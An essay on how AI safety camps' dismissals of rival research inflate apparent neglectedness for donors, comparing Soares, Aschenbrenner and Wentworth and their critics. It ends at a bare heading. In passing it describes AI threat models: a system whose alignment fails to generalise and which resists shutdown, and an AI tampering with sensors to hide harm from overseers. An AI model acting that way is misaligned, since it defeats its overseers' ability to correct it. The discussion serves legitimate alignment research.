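# Motivated reasoning when AI safety camps judge rival research agendas worthless

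## How dismissing other people's work makes a problem look neglected

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about which part of the problem is decisive, and some think almost none of the existing work addresses the part they consider decisive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has said this about the challenges he considers most central, and Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*.

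This kind of statement is a dismissal claim. Donors have good reason to listen to such claims, since money tends to do the most good where few others have spent any. But they also have reason to be careful, because the person making the claim usually works on the approach it makes look neglected. That person may be engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. The claim may still be true even if it benefits the person making it. If it is true, deciding how much money to move is partly a matter of arithmetic.

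### Alignment research and its camps

Researchers use the word "alignment" for several aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three: AI that reliably carries out the tasks people give it, AI whose use does not worsen social ills such as misinformation, and AI that does not pursue harmful goals of its own, up to taking control from humanity. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors serves the first two, but it also makes the model more competent, which a researcher who fears a takeover may count as a loss unless specific countermeasures accompany the training.

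People who share the fear of an AI takeover still disagree about what to do, largely because nobody knows how hard the problem is. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 essay, attributes much of the wide spread of expert opinion to this uncertainty. It refers to a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five levels of difficulty, one of them comparable to the Apollo programme. Someone who thinks alignment is a large but ordinary engineering job will expect ordinary engineering to solve it, while someone who places it a level or two higher will expect the same work to fail when it is needed.

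The field has several agendas, or lines of research, each with its own account of how it would make AI safe. A camp is a group of researchers who share an agenda or a view of where the main difficulty lies. A camp's hard problem is the part of alignment it considers decisive, and camps disagree about which part that is.

The two agendas that matter most for the history of dismissal claims are agent foundations and prosaic alignment. Agent foundations, long associated with MIRI, is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents. Its researchers ask, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or how it should decide when it cannot compute everything that follows from its beliefs. Prosaic alignment researchers work with current machine-learning methods and their likely successors. They train models on human feedback, look for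 ways to check answers too complex for a person to check unaided, and study what goes on inside neural networks. To agent foundations researchers, this work can look like patching systems whose good behaviour will not survive a large jump in capability. Prosaic alignment researchers, in turn, can see agent foundations as proving theorems about agents that no company is going to build.

### How neglectedness guides donors

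Many donors in this area use a framework that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at what later became the funder Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours publishes a quantitative version, which splits the value of one more worker into three factors:

good done per extra worker = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra worker)

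80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is the reciprocal of the number of people already working on a problem, so one newcomer increases the workforce by 0.1% in a field of 1,000 and by 5% in a field of 20. The approach is mainly used to compare whole problems, such as pandemics and global health, but the article also recommends it for choosing between projects within one area, which is how it comes up in a dispute between camps.

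The third factor matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves worse ones for later funding. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort yields about the same benefit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why a research field might behave this way. Suppose that about as many of its problems take ten units of work as take a hundred or a thousand, and that harder problems are on average no more rewarding than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest problems then need about ten times as much work for each new level of difficulty, and get about the same total benefit from each. The pattern does not depend much on how wisely they choose problems. In a spreadsheet model where they work blindly on all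 the problems at once, Cotton-Barratt found that the value of an extra unit of effort fell to about a quarter as total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, compared with a fifth under strictly logarithmic returns.

### The effective count

So far, every worker has counted equally. A field's nominal count is the number of people working in it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". A quality weight is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how much a unit of work counts towards solving the problem. The effective count, E, is the sum of the workers' quality weights.

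If the total value of the work is k log E, where k is a constant that reflects how much each doubling achieves, then one more worker with a weight of 1 adds

k log(E + 1) − k log E ≈ k/E.

A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* proposed much the same model, in which each doubling of "cumulative quality-adjusted efforts" reduces risk by a fixed percentage. The commenter wanted to correct a calculation that divided the whole field's chance of success by the number of researchers. When returns diminish, this method overstates what a newcomer adds, because 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people have.

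In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 20 belong to the speaker's camp. If everyone counts fully, E is 1,000 and one more worker is worth k/1000. If the speaker gives the 980 rivals a weight of 0, E falls to 20 and one more worker in the camp is worth k/20, which is 50 times as much, even though the field's membership and the camp's output haven't changed.

That factor of 50 is sensitive to small changes in the weight given to each rival. With a weight of 0.05, E is 20 + 49 = 69 and the gain falls to about 14 times. With 0.1, E is 118 and the gain is about 8 times. Even at 0.02, the rivals together supply about as much effective work as the camp, which halves the gain. A donor who believes the rivals' work is worthless should therefore expect twice as much from a grant as one who believes it is worth a fiftieth of the camp's, and it is hard to imagine what evidence about a young research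 field could distinguish the two views. Phrases like "almost nobody" and "nearly all" are compatible with any of these weights.

The differences are large by the standards donors use. On 80,000 Hours' scale, two points represent a factor of ten. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and regards a gap of three or less as closer to a toss-up. Counting 20 workers instead of 1,000 adds 3.4 points to a problem's score. Giving rivals' work a weight of 0.1 adds 1.9 points.

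### Why only the ratio of weights matters

The speaker has so far given the camp's own work full marks, which is generous. Let the camp's work have weight v and the rivals' weight w. The effective count is then 20v + 980w, one more camp member adds v to it, and the value of that addition is

kv/(20v + 980w) = k/(20 + 980w/v).

The weights appear only as the ratio w/v. If a researcher believes that 99% of all alignment work is wasted, including the camp's, then v and w are both 0.01, the ratio is 1, and the newcomer is worth k/1000, as in the plain headcount. Pessimism about the whole field therefore doesn't support the claim that one's own part of it is neglected. To support the dismissal claim, the speaker has to know that rival work is much worse than the camp's, which requires a sober estimate of both. Many arguments for dismissal assess only one. For example, a list of reasons why a popular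 method will fail in a very capable system is evidence about w, but it doesn't show whether twenty people proving theorems are any closer to a solution.

The weights also don't change the value of a typical newcomer. If a donor funds the field at large and new workers spread over the camps in the existing proportions, the average newcomer has weight E/1000 and adds (k/E) × (E/1000) = k/1000, whatever the weights are. If the dismissal claim is right, it supports moving money towards one camp, but not the conclusion that alignment in general is 50 times as neglected as people had thought.

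A donor who discounts some researchers' work when measuring neglectedness can easily forget to discount it when estimating solvability. 80,000 Hours allows weighted measures of effort only if the analyst uses the same measure for both. A donor who counts only 20 of 1,000 alignment researchers, but judges progress from the output of all 1,000, breaks that condition. If the other 980 achieved nothing that counts, the donor has to estimate solvability again from what the 20 have done. On the same page, 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. Replacing "alignment" with "the hard problem" is a redefinition of this sort, though it may be correct.

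Any camp can do this calculation in a way that favours itself. If a rival camp of 400 in the same field gives the other 600 people a weight of 0, its effective count is 400. By that count, one more member is worth k/400, which is 2.5 times the k/1,000 it would get by counting everyone equally.

| Weight of outsiders' work relative to the camp's own | Effective count, camp of 20 | Gain over headcount | Effective count, camp of 400 | Gain over headcount |
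|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50× | 400 | 2.5× |
| 0.02 | 39.6 | 25× | 412 | 2.4× |
| 0.05 | 69 | 14× | 430 | 2.3× |
| 0.1 | 118 | 8× | 460 | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | 510 | 2× | 700 | 1.4× |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1× | 1,000 | 1× |

*Effective counts in units of one member of the camp.*

The small camp gains a lot by dismissing its rivals, and much more if it weights their work at 0 rather than 0.1, while the large camp gains little at either weight. This difference comes from the camps' sizes alone, so it would hold even if their arguments were equally good. A donor might give each camp a one-in-ten chance of being wholly right and otherwise count everyone equally. A new member of the small camp is then worth 0.1 × k/20 + 0.8 × k/1000 = 0.0058k, more than five times the 0.00105k for a new member of the large camp. The calculation is valid given its assumptions, and a dismissal claim can therefore sway a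 donor who doesn't believe it. But the result depends heavily on giving both camps equal credence, and a camp may be small either because its insight is hard to see or because most of the people who looked at its arguments found them weak.

### Where the sum breaks down

Returns may not be logarithmic. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay whose author thinks donors give neglectedness too much weight, proposes estimating the rate of diminishing returns from a field's own history. It models value as a power of the resources spent. If value grows as the square root of resources, counting the rivals' work as zero makes a newcomer to the camp of 20 look about 7 times as valuable, rather than 50 times, and if value grows in proportion to resources, it makes no difference.

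Returns might even increase for a while. Someone replying to the commenter who proposed the doubling model gave the example of a person who thinks one researcher is 100 times better than everyone else in the field but still can't solve alignment alone, though a whole organisation of such researchers might. In that case, neglectedness is the wrong factor to consider. The EA Forum entry notes that William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace it with a factor called leverage, which also covers constant and increasing returns. If returns are increasing, having only twenty people would count against a camp.

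The dismissal claim also undermines some of the support for the logarithm. Cotton-Barratt assumes many separate problems, none of which dwarfs the rest, and he expects the approximation to fail near the beginning of a field. Someone who says that one hard problem outweighs everything else, and that only twenty people have begun on it, describes a case that violates the assumption and is also at the early stage where the approximation should fail. In earlier work, however, he argued that the *expected* benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty often still grows roughly with the logarithm of effort, because the effort needed to solve it could be of any order of magnitude. A donor may therefore still use k log E for the expected benefit, but the precise figure of 50 deserves much less trust than the direction of the effect.

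A more serious worry is that the hard problem may be neglected because nobody can make progress on it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which lies behind almost two thirds of global ill health but gets very little direct research, in part because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. Neglectedness is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. In alignment, a bad reason would be streetlighting, which means working on what is easy to make progress on instead of what matters most, and a good reason would be that capable people tried the hard problem for years and failed. Observers can't tell which reason applies just from seeing that few people work on the problem. The second possibility lowers k in the formula, and if k is a fiftieth of what the donor had assumed, this cancels the whole gain from setting the rivals to zero. So a camp that asks for money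 on the grounds that rival work is worthless should also give donors some evidence that its own twenty people are making progress.

### A headcount is also a judgement

Donors who ignore quality weights and count heads are still weighting researchers. A headcount gives a 1 to everyone inside the field's boundary and a 0 to everyone outside. A student in the first month of a fellowship therefore counts the same as the inventor of a method that half the field uses. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI. Those whose job is to make models follow instructions are doing alignment by the first of the three definitions that Jha and colleagues discuss. Anyone who arrives at a figure of about 1,000 has decided that most of them don't count.

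Work that isn't counted as effort on a problem can still contribute a lot to solving it. 80,000 Hours suggests that most progress on ageing has probably come from general biomedical research that wasn't aimed at slowing ageing. The organisation usually counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness, because indirect effort is hard to measure and its usefulness is even harder to judge. It accounts for indirect effort in the solvability score instead. This is a reasonable convention, but someone still has to decide which effort is direct.

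Weights can also be negative. Someone worried about AI takeover might say that research to reduce factual errors makes dangerous systems more competent, and so give it a weight below 0. If each of the 980 rivals has a weight of −0.01, the effective count drops to 10.2, and the problem looks 98 times as neglected as it does by headcount. At a weight of about −0.02, the count reaches zero and the formula no longer gives a meaningful result.

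Valuing 980 pieces of work at zero and valuing all 1,000 at one are both judgments about how much each piece contributes. The second is probably wrong too, because it is very unlikely that every agenda in a field this divided is equally useful. Better estimates lie somewhere in between. A donor who cannot follow a proof about idealised agents, or tell a strong result about the inside of a neural network from a weak one, has to get those estimates from people who can, and most of those people work in one of the camps.

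## Three dismissals of the field compared

Between July 2022 and December 2024, Nate Soares, Leopold Aschenbrenner and John Wentworth each published the conclusion that most technical AI safety work failed to address the hard problem. All three could follow that work. Soares led MIRI, Aschenbrenner believed in machine-learning experiments and had little patience with MIRI's kind of theory, and Wentworth was working on a theory of how minds form concepts. They disagree about what the hard problem is and which few people are working on it, so their verdicts support one another less than they seem to.

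### Three candidates for the hard problem

The earliest candidate is the "sharp left turn". Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI system will at some point start to do well far outside the situations it trained on, in fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour won't carry over along with its abilities. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and humans evolved hunger and a desire for sex as a result. These urges led people to reproduce before anyone could reason about reproduction. Once humans understood it, they could have started eating and having sex purely to have more descendants, but they invented condoms instead.

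In the AI version of this story, a company trains a system in many games and simulations, teaches it to let its operators remove it from a game, and finds that it answers moral questions as well as any others. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes generally capable. Soares expects its skills to keep improving, because almost every task rewards the same habits of accurate and useful thinking. But those habits work for nearly any goal, so no comparable pressure moves the system towards the goal its makers intended. Whatever its goal is, it will usually achieve more by staying switched on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown that its earlier training did not have to counteract. All this could happen without the system rewriting its own code, since humans overtook chimpanzees without doing anything similar.

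Aschenbrenner points to the problem of supervision. Companies align their current models largely by having people rate the outputs. Suppose a future model proposes a long, complicated business plan that includes computer code, and the owner wants to know whether it breaks any laws. People can't rate the plan reliably if they can't follow it, so a method that depends on ratings would stop working. Aschenbrenner considers this a machine-learning problem that researchers can study by experiment, and he is optimistic about solving it.

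Both men therefore expect training on human feedback to fail in very capable systems, but for different reasons. If Aschenbrenner is right, a good way to check answers that people can't check unaided would solve much of the problem, but a system could still pass every check during training and go wrong later if Soares is right.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, is less explicit. He takes it as given that most alignment researchers are streetlighting, says he isn't trying to convince anyone who disagrees, and refers them to a series of his own posts and to Soares's survey of research plans. His one developed example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. An AI that tampers with its sensors can hide a disaster from the people watching, so they can't use the sensor readings to correct the AI. Wentworth thinks researchers reach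 the real problem only when they ask how to manage without trustworthy feedback. This worry is closer to Aschenbrenner's than to Soares's, but Wentworth relies on Soares for the argument against the field, so a donor who reads both is not getting two fully independent assessments.

### How they judged the work

Soares has the clearest test of the three. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he asks whether a plan would help with the sharp left turn if it succeeded on its own terms, regardless of how likely it is to succeed.

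One of the plans is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares objects that nobody knows how to keep a system pursuing any chosen goal through the sharp left turn, so the plan presupposes a solution to the problem it is meant to help with. He would consider an AI that reliably kept turning matter into diamond an enormous advance, and he thinks "truth" is a much trickier concept than "diamond".

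A typical ELK plan trains a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares thinks the reporter will probably lose track when the first system starts to use unfamiliar concepts. If the reporter does keep up, it will have become very capable too, and somebody will have to keep *it* honest. Soares sees Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into narrow services as an attempt to avoid the problem, and he expects somebody to build undivided AI before the narrow services can make the world safe.

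Wentworth's own agenda passes Soares's test. It rests on the hypothesis that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to any capable mind. People could then learn to recognise those concepts even in an alien mind. Soares doubts the hypothesis, but if it were true, it would help people find a concept inside a very capable AI and aim the AI at it. The work of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, two theorists MIRI supported, also passes.

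In a footnote, Soares counts about three MIRI-supported approaches that address part of the problem and one other, natural abstractions, that might help if it went far better than he expects. He would add very ambitious interpretability work, which tries to understand what happens inside a neural network. Two more approaches might make AI slightly safer if someone else solved the core problem, and at least nine either assume the problem away or try to avoid it. By this count, four or five of about fifteen approaches, over a quarter, address part of the problem or might help, and Soares says he was pleasantly surprised by the number. His gloomier conclusion depends on how many hours people put into each approach. That is the number that matters most to a donor estimating neglectedness, but Soares gives only an impression of it, mentioning three to six people doing the sort of theory MIRI supports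 and offering no count of the hours spent on anything else.

Aschenbrenner begins by estimating that the field has about 300 alignment researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. He puts OpenAI's team for the problem he cares about at roughly seven people in a company of 400. These figures would make alignment look neglected even if all 300 researchers were doing superb work. He bases his dismissal of the field on his reading of the research. He looks for work that addresses the core difficulty and comes with a plan that could solve it within five years. He finds very little, and rejects the theorists' work along with most of the rest.

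Wentworth stated his test most plainly when he defended the post in its comments. He asks whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant after other people solve the rest of the problem, since their solutions will change things in ways nobody can yet predict. He thinks most of prosaic alignment fails this test. He exempts some researchers, including most of those he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, who he thought could see ways to approach the hard parts.

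| Kind of work | Soares | Aschenbrenner | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Assumes the hard problem away | Works now, but will fail for superhuman models | Streetlighting |
| Using AI to help people supervise AI | Doesn't discuss it as a separate agenda | Closest thing to a real plan, but too much improvisation | No progress on a likely bottleneck, in the case of debate between AIs |
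| ELK | Assumes the hard problem away | Useful idea, but he doubts the mathematical work that followed | Contains a real hard problem, which most people avoid |
| Interpretability | Endorses it, but counts only far more ambitious versions | Glad of it, but expects it to take too long | Could plausibly succeed with about ten times as long |
| Natural abstractions | Attacks the problem, but will probably fail | Doesn't discuss it | His own agenda |
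| MIRI-style theory | Attacks the problem, but far too slowly | Very sceptical | Favours much of the theory at ILIAD |
| Experiments on current models | Mostly unrelated to the hard problem | The most promising route | Mostly streetlighting, apart from some interpretability |

The three dismissals agree most closely on interpretability. According to all three, it could help but probably won't get far enough in time. Aschenbrenner calls it probably the most broadly respected direction in the field, so it would be strange to give it zero weight based on these three texts.

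### Two lists of useful work that conflict

Aschenbrenner rejects the kind of work done by the theorists whom Soares counts among the few people trying. He is very sceptical that abstract research such as decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, will solve a problem about machine-learning systems. He is excited by a method for detecting whether a model is being honest without needing people to label its answers. Researchers can test it on current models, and it might keep working when people can no longer judge the answers themselves. Soares would presumably ask what keeps the method working after a sharp left turn. He says that people who hope to train a system cleverly and see whether that works are walking straight into razor blades.

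Soares and Aschenbrenner can still both be right that most work misses the problem. Suppose that of Aschenbrenner's 300 researchers, six do the theory Soares favours and twenty others do the experiments Aschenbrenner favours. Soares would say that 294 people are missing the problem, and Aschenbrenner would say 280. They would agree about 274. If those 274 contribute nothing, at least 91% of the field is missing the problem, whoever is right about the other 26. But the donor still has to choose between the six and the twenty, and Soares and Aschenbrenner give opposite advice.

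Their agreement about the 274 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Several good judges would all dismiss most alignment research if most of it were poor, but they would also do so if the research were fine and each judge preferred one style of work and disliked the others. In a later review of Wentworth's post, one reader thought that 80% of it amounted to somebody who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average researcher has different taste. A difference in taste could also explain Aschenbrenner's view of mathematical proofs.

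The agreement is stronger evidence where the judges give separate reasons that a reader can check. The best example is training on human feedback, where Soares and Aschenbrenner predict different failures. Aschenbrenner adds that everyone working on the method accepts that it probably won't scale to superhuman models. But this doesn't show that these researchers, many of whom are trying to replace or extend the method, contribute nothing.

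### Corrections from the people they described

Soares warns that he is probably misunderstanding some of the proposals. He presents most of them through imagined conversations with the researchers, and he asked few of the researchers for feedback because doing so had delayed publication. Many of them then responded in the comments.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose name Soares had attached to the truthfulness plan, replied under Soares's post that he and his co-authors had never meant the plan to solve the hard part of alignment. They hoped that truthful AI would leave society better able to handle such challenges, and that the work would attract talented people who might not otherwise think about alignment. A co-author added that their paper was therefore poor evidence that people who aim at the hard part always miss. A researcher from the ELK project said that Soares had misdescribed how the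 reporter would be used, and that ELK wasn't meant to deal with the sharp left turn. Wentworth, whose agenda had passed, said that he didn't spend most of his time on what the imaginary John claimed to be doing.

Stuart Armstrong made the most awkward correction. Soares had found Armstrong's public writing hard to understand, so he sent Armstrong the relevant section and, at his request, used real quotations. Soares still thought the main idea was that an AI should ask people to label ambiguous data. Armstrong replied that this was a minor part of the method and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. Another researcher complained that the survey left out his agent design. He said he could prove that setting one parameter high enough would stop the agent from trying to kill everyone, but conceded that the design was still far too demanding to run.

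The survey has so many errors that a donor shouldn't rely on its individual verdicts. But several of the corrections support Soares's main factual claim, that few people were working on the problem he had in mind. Cotton-Barratt wasn't trying to solve the hard part, and the ELK researcher said much the same about the sharp left turn. Rohin Shah, whose views Soares had also sketched, said he didn't usually focus on the sharp left turn and would defend that choice. Soares seems to have been right on this point, but the people he criticised mostly disputed that they should have been working on the problem.

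The corrections to Wentworth concern recruitment. He blames much of the streetlighting on university clubs in the effective altruism movement, which he says have been the main source of new alignment researchers, and on the ordinary undergraduates who join them. A representative of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, replied that only about 20% of the people in its last four rounds were undergraduates. About half of those it accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, fewer applicants came from student groups than from personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, the forum LessWrong or 80,000 Hours. MATS has an interest in protecting its reputation, but it also has access to the records. The figures weaken Wentworth's explanation and the remedy he bases on it, though they don't show that the research is good.

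### Whether the hard problem is the right target

The most thorough objection to Soares came from Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the ELK work began. He had spent time around MIRI for years and suspected that he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, but he found the sharp left turn too vague to be useful. He said ARC's researchers write down specific ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as learning a causal model of the world that holds up in new settings, reasoning through long chains of logic, or continuing to learn by trial and error after its release. For each one, they ask whether a proposed alignment method would extend along with the ability. If they find a gap, they add it to a list of problems to work on. Christiano had found real problems this way but none that ruled out the whole approach,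 and he wanted Soares to describe one that did.

Wentworth took Soares's side. He suspected that the hard part might be stating the problem in concrete terms, in which case people who work only on difficulties they can already describe will never reach it. He thought that when one plan after another seems to fail in a similar way, researchers should trust the pattern before they can define it. Christiano replied that he would agree if someone had examined many plausible plans and found that their failures had the sharp left turn in common. But he thought existing plans fail for simpler reasons that people can already describe, so there were no examples from which to infer a further obstacle.

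This disagreement matters to a donor because it concerns what could count as evidence. Soares says a better technical understanding of intelligence would change his mind, as would seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he expects to recognise these levels only when he sees them. He says in advance that he won't be reassured when language models answer moral questions well. He also expects little further warning before it is too late, which he admits is inconvenient. He may be right about all of this, but it leaves an outsider very little to check, whereas Christiano at least describes cases that someone else could examine.

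Richard Ngo, the other researcher in Soares's sketch of Shah's views, gave Soares's position perhaps a 20% chance of being right. He agreed that more people should work on the scenarios in which alignment is hard. Cotton-Barratt agreed too, and was glad that Soares had complained. He worked on other things because he couldn't see the hard part clearly and feared that starting on it too early would produce work he would later consider irrelevant. He preferred to build up knowledge around the problem and return to it from time to time. Soares had dismissed the work of both researchers, but they took his view seriously enough to want more of the work he was asking for. A donor who shares Ngo's estimate could reasonably fund some of that work without believing that everything else is worthless.

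Leo Gao objected to Wentworth's view by pointing to the history of AI. Researchers in language and vision once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that contributed nothing to true understanding, and many still held this view long after the networks had begun making enormous progress. Gao also argued that most work in any field is poor, but that a few people doing good work can still advance it. Wentworth accepted this, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the work that spread. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI research, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and an important paper on what happens as models grow went almost unnoticed. By the end, Wentworth had taken a much milder position than in the post. He agreed with Gao that interpretability might be on track, but thought it would need far more time than the world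 has.

A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. If two problems matter equally and researchers can make progress on only one, they should work on that one. The drunk who searches for his keys under the streetlight is a fool because he knows he lost them in the park, but alignment researchers don't know where the solution lies. Wentworth partly concedes the point, noting that his explanation of why researchers drift towards easy problems would hold even if those problems were the right ones. He therefore can't use this explanation to show that the field has gone wrong, and has to rely on the arguments he links to instead.

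Some readers made the opposite accusation. One called the theory that Wentworth favours a castle in the clouds and thought the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Another observed that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong, and that anyone who sticks with the wrong problem can waste years. This reader thought such stubbornness had probably done as much harm as streetlighting. A third found much of Wentworth's post insightful but doubted that alignment researchers should all try to solve the same problem, since some may do better by following their curiosity.

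Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise ILIAD, so Wentworth's praise covered his work. He was flattered but objected to the post. He thought blanket dismissals were silly and named mainstream work he valued, including tools for finding meaningful features inside neural networks and research on safety through debate. He believes that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and may be crucial, but he also thinks there are many possible futures in which ordinary methods work and theory comes too late or never produces useful results. He worried that the post would antagonise people and make theory harder to defend.

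In one reply to Gietelink Oldenziel, a commenter argued for theory without dismissing anyone. The commenter agreed that mainstream alignment work was valuable, but argued that it already had far more people, so one more researcher would add more to theoretical work. This argument relies only on diminishing returns and the number of people in each camp. It supports a smaller shift of money than Wentworth's post would, but a donor can check most of it.

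### Positions, money and remedies

All three authors propose remedies that would help people who work as they do, but none is simply asking for money. Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015 (*Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*), and in 2022 the organisation did not urgently need funds. According to MIRI (2024), it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019, thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021. Its annual spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million, in 2022, to $7.7 million. MIRI had also begun to cut back its own alignment research in late 2020, so it was doing less of this research when Soares, as its leader, argued that such work was badly neglected.

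Soares discloses the most obvious conflict of interest himself. He says that MIRI, which he directs, funds or has offered to fund nearly everyone he considers to be doing original work that would help with the sharp left turn, and that this is no coincidence. The innocent explanation is that MIRI funds people whose work he admires, but he may also admire the work more because MIRI has funded it. His disclosure doesn't show which is true.

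Other parts of the essay are hard to explain as promotion. Soares endorses interpretability, in which other organisations had invested far more than MIRI, and wants humanity to put more effort into it. He gives credit to approaches he expects to fail. He says he spent several years on the problem and wasn't very good at it. He thinks the research MIRI supports would need about a century to succeed at the previous decade's rate. He asks for more variety, and would be more hopeful if two hundred people were working on a hundred fairly unrelated agendas, even if he didn't believe in any one of them.

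The remark about a century also weakens the case for giving MIRI's theorists more money, because on Soares's own estimates the camp he favours deserves a low quality weight too. A donor can use his test to see what a plan is aimed at, but a quality weight must also reflect the plan's chance of success. A plan that fails the test but might help a little may be worth at least as much as one that passes but has almost no chance of succeeding.

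Aschenbrenner names no employer or funder in his post, and he writes about OpenAI as an outsider. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he had worked for the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had gone bankrupt by the time of the post, and that he later spent a year at OpenAI and then started a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner proposes recruiting excellent machine-learning researchers from outside the field and spending billions of dollars, on the model of the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. This would favour the kind of research he likes, but most of the money would go to people who weren't yet working on alignment. He also says he is glad the existing work is happening.

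Wentworth doesn't say in the post who was paying him. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and would like them to form a community largely separate from the present one. Such recruits would presumably think better of his agenda. He does say that he has only an undergraduate degree himself and that people outside theory can make progress too. Still, of the three remedies, his depends most on accepting the dismissal. More agendas or more machine-learning researchers could be useful even if the existing work is good, but a separate community makes sense mainly if contact with the existing field does harm.

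Loyalty doesn't explain the whole pattern either, since Kosoy and Gietelink Oldenziel both criticised people who had praised them. Soares had praised Kosoy's work, and MIRI had supported it. Kosoy liked much of Wentworth's post, but she also thought that MIRI had suffered from being an echo chamber and, out of hubris, had paid too little attention to earlier research.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

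MIRI eventually concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and turned to warning governments and the public. According to a passage quoted under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believe that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they have found ways to enhance human intelligence. This makes it unlikely that the 2022 essay was written only to promote agent foundations.

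MIRI did raise money later. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set a target of $6 million for the organisation's first fundraiser in six years. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds, and that MIRI received two further gifts: $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. By then MIRI was raising money mainly for its public campaign. A low opinion of alignment research helps that campaign too, because a warning is more urgent if nobody is about to solve the problem.

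Some researchers had meanwhile become much more hopeful. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from early 2026, describes how Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in further speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough because models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, and because progress has been so smooth that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He too is dismissing research, but for hopeful reasons. If he is right, research on the sharp left turn attracts few people because it isn't needed.

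The same article includes a reply from people who work on mainstream methods. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that the crucial test would be overseeing systems smarter than people. This is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's hard problem, raised by researchers whose own methods would have to pass the test. But they don't conclude that those methods are useless. Greenblatt said that basic techniques for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

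Ngo moved in the other direction. In a 2026 retrospective, he called alignment research that closely resembles ordinary AI development one of the community's continuing mistakes. He also regretted pushing alignment researchers to adopt mainstream machine learning concepts. A change of mind that reflects badly on someone's own record is better evidence of sincerity than praise for an agenda they never left, though sincere people can still be wrong.

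The sharp left turn remains in dispute. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the argument, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the conflict to different assumptions about how autonomously future systems will act and how closely people will supervise them, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Identifying these assumptions is more useful than another list of agendas that fail, because other researchers can debate how much supervision a system will have, and to some extent observe it, without first agreeing on what the hard problem is.

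Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, rejects the goal all the camps share, arguing that human values provide no fixed target and that well-aligned systems could still harm society through their interactions. This argument gives a donor no reason to prefer one alignment camp to another.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closest to defending the suspicion behind all three dismissals. It examines plans to hand alignment research over to AI systems, but part of its argument also applies to human researchers. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for the decisive experiment, because it might consist of releasing a dangerous system. Most alignment research could therefore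 be wrong at any given time without anyone being able to tell. But Bowkis and colleagues also list the tasks on which they think human judgement is systematically flawed, including deciding how to divide resources between research directions, which is what Soares, Aschenbrenner and Wentworth were all doing.

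## Motivated reasoning and how it differs from honest disagreement

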